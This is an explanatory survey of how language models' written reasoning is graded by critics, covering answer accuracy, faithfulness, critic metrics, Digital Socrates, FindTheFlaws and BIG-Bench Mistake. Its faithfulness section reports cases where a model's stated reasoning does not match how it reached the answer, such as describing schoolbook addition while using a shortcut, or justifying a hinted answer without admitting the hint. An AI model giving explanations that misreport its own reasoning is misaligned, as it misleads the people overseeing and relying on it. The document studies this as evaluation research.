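# Evaluating language models' explanations by critiquing them

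## What a critique of an explanation is, and what answer accuracy misses

A language model can write out reasons along with its answer to a question. This written reasoning is its explanation. It may be one short paragraph or a chain of several hundred steps, which researchers usually call a chain of thought. An explanation split into numbered steps is a trace. Most evaluators ignore the explanation. They compare the final answer with a reference answer, the one a dataset records as correct, and report answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the two match.

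Critique-based evaluation grades the explanation itself. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the explanation and decides whether it is sound. A judge that also writes out what is wrong and why is a critic. Its critique identifies the flaw, where it occurs, why it is a flaw and sometimes how to fix it. *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) defined this as a task, "explanation critiquing", with its own dataset. A process reward model (PRM) is similar to a critic, but it gives each step a score and usually no reason. According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a PRM is in practice a language model with a small extra output layer trained to predict a number.

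Take an invented question. A train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 11:10 and averages 80 km/h. How far does it travel? Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. From 9:40 to 11:10 is 1 hour 30 minutes.
2. 1 hour 30 minutes is 1.3 hours.
3. 80 × 1.3 = 120, so the train travels 120 km.

The answer is right, so an evaluator who looks only at answers gives full marks. But 30 minutes is half an hour, so step 2 should use 1.5 hours, and the multiplication in step 3 is also wrong (80 × 1.3 is 104). A useful critique would identify the error in step 2, give the correct conversion, and perhaps add that step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps.

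Crossing the answer with the reasoning gives four combinations.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 1.5 hours; 80 × 1.5 = 120 | 1.3 hours; 80 × 1.3 = 120 |
| **Wrong answer** | 1.5 hours; 80 × 1.5 = 120, but the dataset lists 130 as correct | 1.5 hours; 80 × 1.5 = 130 |

Answer accuracy completely misses flawed reasoning when the answer is right. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions and found 130 with a right answer and clean reasoning, 83 with a wrong answer and an error, and 24 with a right answer and an error. They note that a model can reach a right answer despite flawed reasoning if, for example, it has memorised the item, makes a lucky guess, or makes an error that cancels out. In most of those 24 solutions, the conclusion did not depend on the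 error, so "flawed" covers everything from a slip in a side remark to an argument that fails. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, describe a practical problem this creates when developers train new models on traces that older models wrote. A filter that keeps every trace with a right answer also keeps those with flawed reasoning.

When the answer is wrong and the reasoning is flawed, answer accuracy also doesn't show how much of the reasoning was right. The trace that ends in 80 × 1.5 = 130 contains a correct plan, a correct conversion and one arithmetic slip, but it gets the same zero as a trace that divides speed by time. Gu and colleagues rated explanations from 0 to 5 and found that some with wrong answers still made valid points, which matters to anyone trying to repair the model. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026)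 criticize answer accuracy mainly because it gives little help in debugging the process behind an individual solution.

The remaining combination, sound reasoning with a wrong answer, should be nearly impossible, because valid reasoning from true premises leads to a true conclusion. When it occurs, the reference answer may well be wrong. In *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding in mathematics, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this combination in fewer than 1% of cases and excluded them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. They also dropped a question about metal fatigue because the dataset's answer assumed a limit of 10 million load cycles, when 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 1 million would be marked wrong even if its reasoning were sound.

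### Truth, support and faithfulness

Asking whether an explanation is good combines three questions: whether each step is true, whether the steps support the answer, and whether they are the reasons the model actually used. The field's terms for these questions are confusing and inconsistent.

Each step in an explanation is true or false on its own. Step 2 of the train trace, for example, is false regardless of the steps around it. Support is whether the answer follows from the reasons as written. An explanation can have true steps without support, or support despite a false step. "The train averages 80 km/h; the trip ends before noon; so it travels 120 km" contains only true statements, but they do not establish the distance. "The trip takes 1.3 hours; 80 × 1.3 = 104; so it travels 104 km" has a false first step, but its conclusion follows from that step.

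Lee and Hockenmaier's survey makes finer distinctions. It separates groundedness (the step agrees with the information in the question), validity (the step contains no error, or follows from earlier steps), coherence (earlier steps have supplied what this step needs) and utility (the step helps to reach the right answer). Their example of incoherence is a step that adds 42 to 16 without any earlier explanation of where the 42 came from. Ling and colleagues make a coarser distinction between flaws inside a step and flaws in how the steps fit together, such as a missing step, which a judge that inspects steps one at a time can easily overlook.

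An explanation is faithful if it reports the process that produced the model's answer, whether or not its argument is good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Their definition is still in use. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes it in a prompt, asking for reasoning that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Many papers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an explanation and its source text, but this is groundedness and is unrelated to what happened inside the model.

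A sound explanation can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. A critic would find no mistake in that description, but it leaves out the lookup step. A flawed explanation can also be faithful, because models sometimes reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness, one of their criteria for a faithful explanation, is not a strict requirement.

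A critique can address an explanation's truth and support. It cannot settle whether the explanation is faithful, though it can find evidence that it is not. In the train trace, the written steps do not lead to 120, so something unwritten probably did. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction and note that a reader can discover it without access to the model. Other failures are not visible in the text. If someone slips a hint into the prompt and the model justifies the hinted answer, the usual way to find out is to change the hint and see whether the answer changes. If the model takes a shortcut internally while writing a coherent derivation, only an examination of its internals will show it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of paths: information should run from the prompt through the explanation to the answer, but an explanation can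 contain everything needed for the answer while the model answers straight from the prompt.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how much of this a judge can recover from text. From each point in a trace, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's "advantage" is Q − V, where V is that share before the step and Q is the share after it, so it measures how far the step moved the model towards its original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps looked nearly identical, both of the form "maybe I made an error", but one left the probability of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

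Du and colleagues then asked judges to pick out the steps that had moved the probability by more than 0.1, which were about 2% of the total. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and noise in the estimates limits even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. These results come from small models doing mathematics, and advantage captures only part of faithfulness, because a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero if the model was certain to take that step anyway. Still, a critic that cannot tell which steps moved the probability cannot certify that the stated reasons were the ones that led to the answer.

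### Earlier ways of scoring explanations

Before critiques, researchers who wanted to go beyond answer accuracy mostly paid people to read a sample of explanations. Human annotation is still the standard for checking other methods, but it is slow and expensive, and hard material needs experts. A cheaper method compares the explanation with a human-written reference by word overlap (as ROUGE does) or similarity in meaning. This works poorly for reasoning because a wrong step can look almost identical to a correct one ("80 × 1.3 = 120" differs from "80 × 1.5 = 120" by one character), and a correct solution by an unexpected route may share few words with the reference.

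Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced *ROSCOE* as an attempt at better numerical measures. It is a suite of 18 scores in four families, each score running from 0 to 1. One family measures how closely each step aligns with the question. A model turns sentences into vectors, and the alignment of a step h with the source text is (1 + the highest cosine similarity between h and any source sentence s) / 2. Another family uses a classifier to estimate the probability that two steps contradict each other, and subtracts the highest such probability from 1. A third covers similarity between whole texts, including repetition, and the fourth covers fluency. ROSCOE calls its average alignment score "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the source text.

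When the team deliberately corrupted explanations, the best ROSCOE scores tracked the corruption closely, with rank correlations between about 0.79 and 1.0. The best correlations with human judgements of real model output ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, even after choosing the most favourable score and error type for each dataset. The cut-offs also didn't transfer between datasets, since a threshold that caught repeated steps in one would have marked nearly every explanation in another as faulty, including the uncorrupted ones.

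ReCEval (Prasad et al., 2023) scores correctness and informativeness. For informativeness, it uses a quantity that Lee and Hockenmaier write as −log g′(a | q) + log g(a | q, t), where g′ is the probability a model assigns to answer a given only question q, and g is the probability it assigns given both q and the text t. A step that raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. This is a sensible way to measure how much a step helps a model reach an answer, but a persuasive false step could score well on it.

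Researchers still use ROSCOE, but in 2026 Ling and colleagues ran into a limitation of such scores. When they gave four models the correct answer in advance, the ROSCOE scores on one commonsense dataset rose for all four. They attribute the gain to the scoring procedure, which compares the explanation with a field containing the correct option, because the models were copying that option. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.83 that this happened, or which step of an explanation failed. Critiques are meant to identify the failed step.

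### Measuring a critic

Critics need to be scored too, and an invented example shows the measures. Experts read 100 explanations and judge 60 sound and 40 flawed. All 60 sound explanations end in the right answer. Of the 40 flawed ones, 15 end in the right answer and 25 in a wrong one, so the model that wrote all 100 has an answer accuracy of 75%. A critic then reads the same explanations. It flags 36 of the flawed ones and 30 of the sound ones, and in 18 of the flawed ones it names the step where the first error occurs.

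Detection means flagging an explanation that contains an error somewhere. The critic flags 36 of the 40 flawed explanations, or 0.90, and correctly passes 30 of the 60 sound ones, or 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, here 0.70. Chance is 0.5, and a critic that flags everything also scores 0.5, (1 + 0) / 2. Plain accuracy doesn't guard against critics that give every explanation the same verdict. A critic that passed everything would score 0.60, because 60 of the 100 explanations are sound.

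Localization means naming the step where the first error occurs. Yeadon and colleagues define exact localization as the share of all flawed traces in which the judge both flags the trace and names the correct step. The judge did this in 18 of 40 flawed traces, or 0.45. Missing the error and blaming the wrong step count equally as failures. Only the first error is used because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, annotators have no clear way to label the steps that follow it. If a trace computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later algebra may be correct but still rest on the wrong value.

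ProcessBench F1 measures both how well a critic locates errors and how well it recognizes sound work. It is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed traces, where it must identify the exact step, and its accuracy on sound traces. With accuracies of 0.45 and 0.50, F1 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.50 / (0.45 + 0.50), or about 0.47. Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a critic that passes every trace scores zero. A PRM can be evaluated the same way if a rule converts its step scores into an error location. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which uses the same F1, selects the first step that scores below 0.5.

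An answer check used in place of the critic would only compare each explanation's final answer with the reference. It would flag the 25 explanations with wrong answers and pass the rest.

| | Critic | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed explanations flagged | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Sound explanations passed | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Exact localization | 0.45 | 0 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 0.47 | 0 |
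| Flawed explanations with a right answer, flagged | at least 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The answer check has a clearly higher balanced accuracy than the critic, even though it ignores the reasoning. These numbers are invented, but Yeadon and colleagues report 0.888 for the same kind of check on their physics solutions. The check's score depends heavily on how many flawed explanations end in a wrong answer. If only 5 of the 40 had, its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.56. The check also needs a trustworthy reference answer, which nobody has for a new problem. The critic missed only 4 flawed explanations, so it caught at least 11 of the 15 that the check missed because their final answers were correct.

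The critic's score of 0.70 also makes it look better than it is, though in a different way. It wrongly flags half of all sound explanations, so the rarer errors are, the smaller the share of its flags that are correct. Among 1,000 explanations with 50 flawed ones, the same critic would raise 45 correct flags and 475 false ones. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.70, but fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

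All of these figures depend on the rules experts used to label errors, and those rules differ. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false merely because its proof is missing. A critic that objects to gaps in a proof could therefore do well on one set of labels and badly on the other.

The figures also don't depend on the reason a critic gives. A critic could correctly name step 2 of the train trace but give as its reason that 9:40 to 11:10 is two hours. It would get full credit for localization even though its critique is false.

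## Digital Socrates: naming the main flaw in science and commonsense explanations

Someone has to read a critic's reasons to judge whether they are good. Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle paid people to do this for 810 critiques of explanations in grade-school science and everyday common sense. The work first appeared in 2023 and then at a conference in August 2024. The team also defined the task of explanation critiquing, built a dataset called DS Critique Bank, and trained two small critics, both called Digital Socrates.

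A critique in their format has five parts:

1. The most significant flaw, written as a sentence that makes sense on its own and quotes the explanation where possible.
2. The type of flaw, from a list of eight, or "None".
3. A general suggestion, which addresses the misconception behind the flaw and could apply to other questions. It should not give away the answer.
4. A specific suggestion, which points towards the right reasoning for this question.
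5. A score for the explanation, from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely correct). A 2 means that it makes valid points but is mostly incorrect.

The instructions tell the critic not to be picky. If an explanation is reasonable and gives some meaningful evidence for its answer, the critic should write "None", even if the explanation argues only from plausibility.

In one example from Gu and colleagues, a model had to choose which of four things is a short-term store of carbon. It chose limestone and wrote that limestone forms from calcium carbonate, which it called a short-term store. The correct answer was carbohydrates in fruit and vegetables. Digital Socrates quoted the sentence about limestone, labelled it incorrect information and gave the explanation a score of 2. Its general suggestion was to distinguish carbon that living things can easily use from carbon locked away for the long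 term. Its specific suggestion was that limestone builds up over a long period and is therefore a long-term store. This is a good critique, and although it never mentions carbohydrates, a student who understood the general suggestion could probably work out the correct answer.

### Eight types of flaw

The eight types are modelled on the questions a Socratic teacher asks about evidence, assumptions, implications and so on. In the table below, the examples for missing information and incomplete reasoning are invented. The others paraphrase explanations that Gu and colleagues collected.

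| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The model misreads the question or the options | A pencil's tip keeps breaking on a sheet of paper. Asked which of the two is weak, the model picks the paper |
| Lack of justification | The model gives an answer with no real reason | "The right answer will be the one that describes how to open a bolt" |
| Incorrect information | A stated fact is false | The Sun burns sulfur |
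| Missing information | A crucial fact or perspective is absent | Asked whether a plant will thrive in a cupboard, the model considers soil and water but not light |
| Incorrect reasoning | A step does not follow | A shorter ramp means a shorter push, so it takes less force |
| Incomplete reasoning | The reasons stop before they reach the answer | "Iron rusts in damp air, so store the nails in oil", with nothing about oil keeping air and water out |
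| Inconsistent answer | The answer differs from the explanation's own conclusion | The reasons favour option C, and the model answers D |
| Irrelevant | A fact or step has no bearing on the question | A reminder that healthy plants need water, nutrients and light, in answer to something else |

Answer accuracy is especially misleading when a model's answer contradicts its explanation. One question asks why a bear cub learns to stay away from unknown bears. GPT-3.5 explained that the cub's mother teaches it to, which was option C, and gave reasons against the other options, including D, that unknown bears look harmless. It then answered D. An answer check correctly marks this wrong, but the failure is in the link between the explanation and the answer, not in what GPT-3.5 knew about bears. Its reasons are a little thin, but they support C. Good reasoning almost never comes with a wrong answer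 when the answer is the explanation's own conclusion, but D was not the conclusion of this explanation.

The flaw types overlap. GPT-4 classed the pencil explanation as incorrect reasoning, while the larger Digital Socrates critic classed it as a misunderstanding, and both labels are defensible. The claim that longer spines caused a genetic change in a fish appears twice in the data, labeled once as incorrect reasoning and once as incorrect information. Annotators could list several types for one explanation, but in about 8% of cases no two annotators listed the same type.

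### The dataset and the two critics

DS Critique Bank contains 26,478 critiques covering 4,091 multiple-choice questions. Most of the science questions come from ARC, a collection of grade-school questions, and most of the commonsense ones come from six datasets about everyday situations, such as what a person will probably do next. Four "student" models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-70B and Llama2-7B) answered the questions and explained their answers. The team prompted each model in three styles, including one that allowed at most three sentences and one that called for numbered background facts.

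GPT-4 wrote the first critiques. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then listed the flaws they saw in each explanation and scored it before seeing GPT-4's critique, which they rated from 0 to 3. The order matters because reading a fluent critique can convince someone that an explanation has a flaw it doesn't have. Critiques rated 2 (mostly good and helpful, but improvable) or 3 counted as good. Two of the authors also edited another 198 critiques by hand.

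People rated or edited only 4,248 of the 26,478 critiques, about 16%, so the total makes the human checking look more extensive than it was. Most of the others belong to the test set, in which three critics (GPT-4 and the two versions of Digital Socrates) each critiqued the same 6,600 explanations. Workers rated the critiques for only 270 of those explanations. Ai2 keeps the unrated critiques in separate files, so anyone who reuses the data can tell which ones a person has checked.

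To build their own critics, Gu and colleagues first trained the chat versions of Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B to answer about 50,000 plain questions. They then trained the models on critiques, in order of how closely people had checked them: 2,032 unrated ones from GPT-4, 1,640 that workers had rated good, and finally the 198 edited ones, which the models saw twice. The team also limited critiques that found no flaw to half of the training data, presumably so that the critics would not learn to write "None" by default. In total, the training used fewer than 4,000 critiques, which is very few for such an open-ended task.

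### Similar accuracy, different flaws

Among explanations that came with a right answer, 13% had a flaw. This figure is based on GPT-4 critiques that workers rated good, and on questions that the team deliberately weighted towards hard ones (Llama2-7B got about 30% of them right, against its usual 60%), so the share on an ordinary set of questions could well be different. The workers' own scores also show that a right answer can come with a flawed explanation, since explanations with right answers received every score from 5 down to 0.

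The comparison of GPT-3.5 with Llama2-70B best shows why flaw types are worth recording. The two models performed similarly on the science questions, with 84% and 81% of answers correct and average explanation scores of 4.43 and 4.18. But their explanations for wrong answers differed in how often each flaw was the main one. Incorrect information was the main flaw in 41% of GPT-3.5's and 53% of Llama2-70B's, while an inconsistent answer was the main flaw in 33% of GPT-3.5's and only 8% of Llama2-70B's.

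A developer would want to improve the two models differently. Llama2-70B might benefit from looking facts up, whereas GPT-3.5 might gain a good deal from checking that its answer matches its explanation before submitting it. Gu and colleagues suggest both remedies but did not test them. The percentages are rough because they are based on only about 50 wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and 60 from Llama2-70B, but a gap of 33% to 8% is unlikely to be due to chance.

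The most common flaw behind wrong answers also depended on the subject. For all four models, it was misunderstanding on commonsense questions, at 45% to 56%, and incorrect information on science questions.

### How people rated the critiques

Three workers rated each critique in the test sample, which covered 270 explanations.

| | GPT-4 | Digital Socrates 13B | Digital Socrates 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
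| Critiques rated good | 92% | 82% | 75% |
| Rated good, estimated for the full test set | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Flaw type overlaps with the workers' types | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Score within 1 point of the workers' score | 88% | 87% | 88% |

The estimates in the second row are higher because all three critics found no flaw in 57% of the explanations in the full test set. The team left most of these cases out of the sample because they were less interesting to annotate. Workers agreed with "None" in the few they saw, and the estimates assume they would agree in the rest. The first row is therefore a better guide to how well a critic does when at least one critic finds a flaw. Even the first row may be slightly too high, since experts judged 86% of GPT-4's critiques to be good, while the crowd workers judged 92% good.

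The critics differ little on the last two rows. The 7B model matches or beats GPT-4 on both, yet workers rejected a quarter of its critiques and only 8% of GPT-4's. Agreement on a label and a score is evidently a poor substitute for reading the critique. Both measures are also lenient, since a worker could list several types and a score could be off by a full point on a six-point scale and still count as agreement. All three critics also saw the correct answer in their prompts, so they could infer from a mismatch that something had gone wrong before they considered the explanation.

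The 7B model sometimes produced self-contradictory critiques. Llama2-70B correctly explained that living things are organised from cell to tissue to organ to organ system. The 7B critic quoted this as incorrect information, gave the explanation a 2, and then offered the same order as its correction. In the bear cub case, the 13B critic correctly reported an inconsistent answer, while the 7B critic reported a misunderstanding. Its specific suggestion was that D was correct according to the answer sheet, but that the explanation should focus on why C was correct.

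### The lawnmower

A longer example shows how a critique can look right and still be of little use. Dennis notices that his lawnmower's engine is noisy and gets very hot. The question asks what best describes the heat and noise, and the options are a change in phase, thermal expansion, an increase in entropy and mechanical advantage. The answer key has entropy. GPT-3.5's explanation went roughly like this:

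1. The engine is loud.
2. It also becomes very hot.
3. Sound and heat are two kinds of energy.
4. Both come from the conversion of the fuel's energy into mechanical energy.

It answered mechanical advantage.

The 13B critic picked out step 4 and labelled it incorrect information. Its general suggestion was that mechanical energy is the energy of motion and thermal energy is the energy of heat. Its specific suggestion was that the noise comes from the engine's vibration, and the heat from friction and burning fuel. It gave the explanation a score of 2. Gu and colleagues say the critic accurately caught a somewhat subtle error.

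It is plausible to object to step 4, but the step is more loosely worded than false. An engine turns fuel into motion by burning it, and noise and heat are by-products. According to the specific suggestion, the heat comes from combustion and not from this conversion, but combustion is how the conversion happens.

The more obvious fault comes after step 4. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a machine such as a lever multiplies force, and none of the four steps involves that. GPT-3.5 may have gone from "mechanical energy" to "mechanical advantage" because both terms contain "mechanical". "Incorrect reasoning" or "incomplete reasoning" would have been a better label.

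The specific suggestion also doesn't mention entropy. A student who followed it would know more about where the noise and heat come from but would still have no reason to choose the answer marked correct. Its focus on heat might even make thermal expansion seem more plausible.

GPT-4's critique of the same explanation quotes the same step and assigns the same flaw type and score. But its general suggestion describes noise and heat as energy dissipated in less useful ways, and its specific suggestion is that they represent an increase in entropy. Unlike the other critique, GPT-4's leads to the answer.

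### What the format leaves out

Limiting a critique to one flaw keeps it short, but a student who repairs the main flaw could still have several others, and such critiques can't be used to count errors. This is a problem in fields where one mistake leads to another. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of error-finding in medical reasoning, requires a verdict on every step because clinical errors can spread and occur together, though each verdict is only a plus or a minus.

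Digital Socrates also has no outside source of facts, so it has to judge a claim about limestone or magnets from what Llama2 learned in training. Like any other language model, it can invent facts. This is a serious limitation because incorrect information is the most common flaw in the science explanations.

The explanations are short and written in ordinary language. Gu and colleagues encouraged others to try the critics on other kinds of reasoning, but did not test them on arithmetic, formal logic or long documents. They also did not test whether a student model does better after reading the suggestions. Two of the five parts of a critique are meant to help someone fix the explanation, but the only evidence that they help is that crowd workers liked the critiques.

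### Later tests in medicine, science and law

Crowd workers can judge a critique about bear cubs, but critiques about surgery or contract law need experts, which makes good tests expensive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid for many such tests in *FindTheFlaws*. Clinicians examined GPT-4's explanations for 222 hard medical exam questions and wrote down what was wrong with them, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Experts also prepared two explanations for each of 191 graduate-level science questions, one sound and one deceptive, with the deceptive one meant to be subtle enough to fool non-experts.

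Five models then judged the explanations without seeing an answer key. A Claude Sonnet model, one of the five judges, compared each judge's objection with the expert's. In the table, "named" is the share of all flawed explanations for which the two objections matched. The last row is a human baseline from clinicians who did not write the reference notes.

| Judge | Medicine: flawed, flagged | Medicine: flaw named | Medicine: sound, passed | Science: flawed, flagged | Science: flaw named | Science: sound, passed |
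|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Clinician | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.92 | – | – | – |

Every judge flags many more flawed explanations than it correctly diagnoses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini do equally well at flagging flawed explanations in medicine, but o3-mini names the clinician's objection noticeably more often. Some of the gap between flagging and diagnosis probably isn't due to judges' mistakes, because an explanation can have two flaws and a judge gets no credit for reporting the one the expert didn't write down. Clinicians also rarely reproduced each other's objections, so the experts are not a firm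 standard.

In science, some judges also flagged far too many explanations as flawed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, caught 96% of the flawed explanations but rejected 62% of the sound ones.

A model that critiques arguments well in one field may do worse in another. Recchia and colleagues also had doctors and attorneys annotate arguments sentence by sentence. In arguments about surgery, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each named the experts' objection for about 82% of the flawed sentences. On contract and evidence law, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 82% and o3-mini fell to 46%. That drop is large, though there were only ten legal questions and the uncertainty on o3-mini's figure runs from 27% to 65%.

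The flawed explanations in the table above all end in a wrong answer, so they leave out bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, which an answer check cannot catch. Recchia and colleagues covered such cases with arguments about whether a piece of code works. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. The five judges named the annotator's objection in 33% to 61% of flawed arguments with a wrong verdict, but in only 7% to 24% of those with a right verdict. A second annotator matched the first in 60% of the wrong-verdict cases and 26% of the right-verdict ones, so flaws behind a right verdict are harder to agree on as well as harder to find.

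*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reported far more bad reasoning behind right answers than the 13% in DS Critique Bank. On 175 questions about US civil procedure, GPT-4o chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its explanations had both a right answer and no flawed step, so about 40% of its right answers had flawed explanations.

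The judge, also GPT-4o, flagged too many steps. In a check against human labels on 120 explanations by other models, it wrongly flagged 44 of 405 sound steps, or 11%. GPT-4o's explanations had five or six steps on average. If false flags fall on steps independently, an entirely sound explanation of that length would avoid a false flag only a little more than half the time. Human labels suggest a smaller gap between right answers and sound explanations. On 30 questions labelled by people, GPT-4-turbo answered 60% correctly and gave fully sound explanations for 50%. The automatic judge's figures for the same model on all 175 questions were 72.5% and 41.7%.

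One of the paper's examples looks like such a false flag. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and hasn't decided whether to stay. Legally her home is now Colorado, because she has no definite plan to leave, and the model answered correctly. The judge objected to one step, which called her intent "somewhat ambiguous", because her plans were open-ended. Based on that objection alone, it recorded a correct conclusion from false premises. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they introduce the case.

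Mishra and colleagues also had trouble with loosely defined flaw types. Their judge and annotators often disagreed about whether a step was a misinterpretation, an irrelevance or a fabrication, so the team began comparing written descriptions of the error as well as the labels.

Medical judges can err in the opposite direction. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 model outputs on rare diseases that medical experts had given at most 0.25 out of 1. Four judges scored them with the correct diagnosis in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the outputs. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, passed every output for which it gave a valid score. These models are small and fairly old, so the result is no guide to the best judges of 2026, but it shows that medical training alone doesn't make a model a good medical critic.

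The same study found a pattern similar to the inconsistent answer in a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. In 69% of the model's wrong diagnoses, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its reasoning. This criterion is looser than the one in Digital Socrates, since a model can consider a diagnosis and reject it without contradicting itself.

M. and colleagues blame fluency for much of the judges' leniency. One possible remedy is to split the explanation into steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), which audits explanations for 1,273 medical exam questions, gives the judge one step at a time and instructs it to ignore how confident the step sounds. But a judge working this way would miss the bear cub error, because no single step contains it.

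Giving the judge something to check against may work better. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests how well judges assess the actions, more than the explanations, of AI agents that work with patient records. The researchers made 416 faulty runs by planting errors in correct ones. Six judges became significantly more reliable when they could see the clinical evidence. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18.

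## BIG-Bench Mistake: finding the first wrong step in simple tasks

Expert labels are an unreliable standard for evaluating judges in medicine and law. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by choosing tasks so simple that people almost always agree on where the first mistake is. They collected 2,186 traces written by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, and labelled each with the number of its first wrong step or with "no mistake". They named the dataset BIG-Bench Mistake because its tasks come from the BIG-Bench collection.

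The five tasks are putting words in alphabetical order, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), evaluating a long arithmetic expression, and closing a string of nested brackets correctly ("Dyck languages"). PaLM 2 did badly on all of them, which ensured that there were mistakes to find.

For every task except the bracket task, at least three people read each trace step by step and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators could see the right answer, so these figures don't show how well people would do without it. A program labelled the bracket traces by comparing each step with the correct one.

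One trace sorts the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. In paraphrase:

1. The first letters are h (8), p (16), p (16) and c (3).
2. So credulity comes first, then hypochlorite, then ponderosa and phone in an order still to be settled.
3. The second letters of those two are o (15) and h (8).
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The answer is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

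The label is step 4 because that step omits "hypochlorite". Step 5 restores the word without comment and the final answer is right, so checking only the answer would miss the mistake. The mistake is mild, since the three words in step 4 are in the correct order and a judge could defend the step as true but incomplete. To get credit, the judge has to follow the convention that dropping a word is an error.

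Right answers with a flawed step were common in some tasks. Of the 986 bracket traces, 504 had a wrong answer but 650 contained a mistake, so at least 146 traces with right answers were flawed. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contained a mistake. In arithmetic, at least 17 traces had a wrong answer but no marked mistake. Before annotation, the team had removed the first step of every arithmetic trace, which PaLM 2 had copied from a faulty example in its prompt, and this may explain some of these cases.

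### Three ways of asking

Tyen and colleagues tested five models as judges, giving each one three worked examples. They tried three ways of asking:

- **Whole trace.** The judge reads everything and replies with the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there isn't one.
- **Step by step.** For each step, the judge sees the trace up to that point and says only whether the step is correct. The first step it rejects is its answer.
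- **Step by step with written reasoning.** The judge works through its check of each step in writing before giving a verdict.

A judge got credit only for naming the exact step, or for correctly saying there was no mistake. GPT-4 got the best overall score, 52.87%, when asked step by step. It scored 39.80% on whole traces and 43.40% with written reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo never reached 15% overall. When asked about whole word-sorting traces, it accepted every mistake-free trace but located none of the 266 mistakes, so its score of 11.33% was the share of traces that were mistake-free.

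It may seem odd that GPT-4 did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Its results on the bracket task show what went wrong.

| GPT-4 on bracket traces | Whole trace | Step by step | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed: first mistake located | 7% | 41% | 44% |
| Sound: passed | 98% | 79% | 14% |

Written reasoning located slightly more mistakes but caused far more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because every extra piece of output is another chance to see a mistake that isn't there. If a judge wrongly rejects a sound step with probability p, and its checks are independent, it will flag a sound trace of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, it will flag a sound ten-step trace about 40% of the time, and a sound trace of 24.5 steps, the average length of the bracket traces, about 72% of the time.

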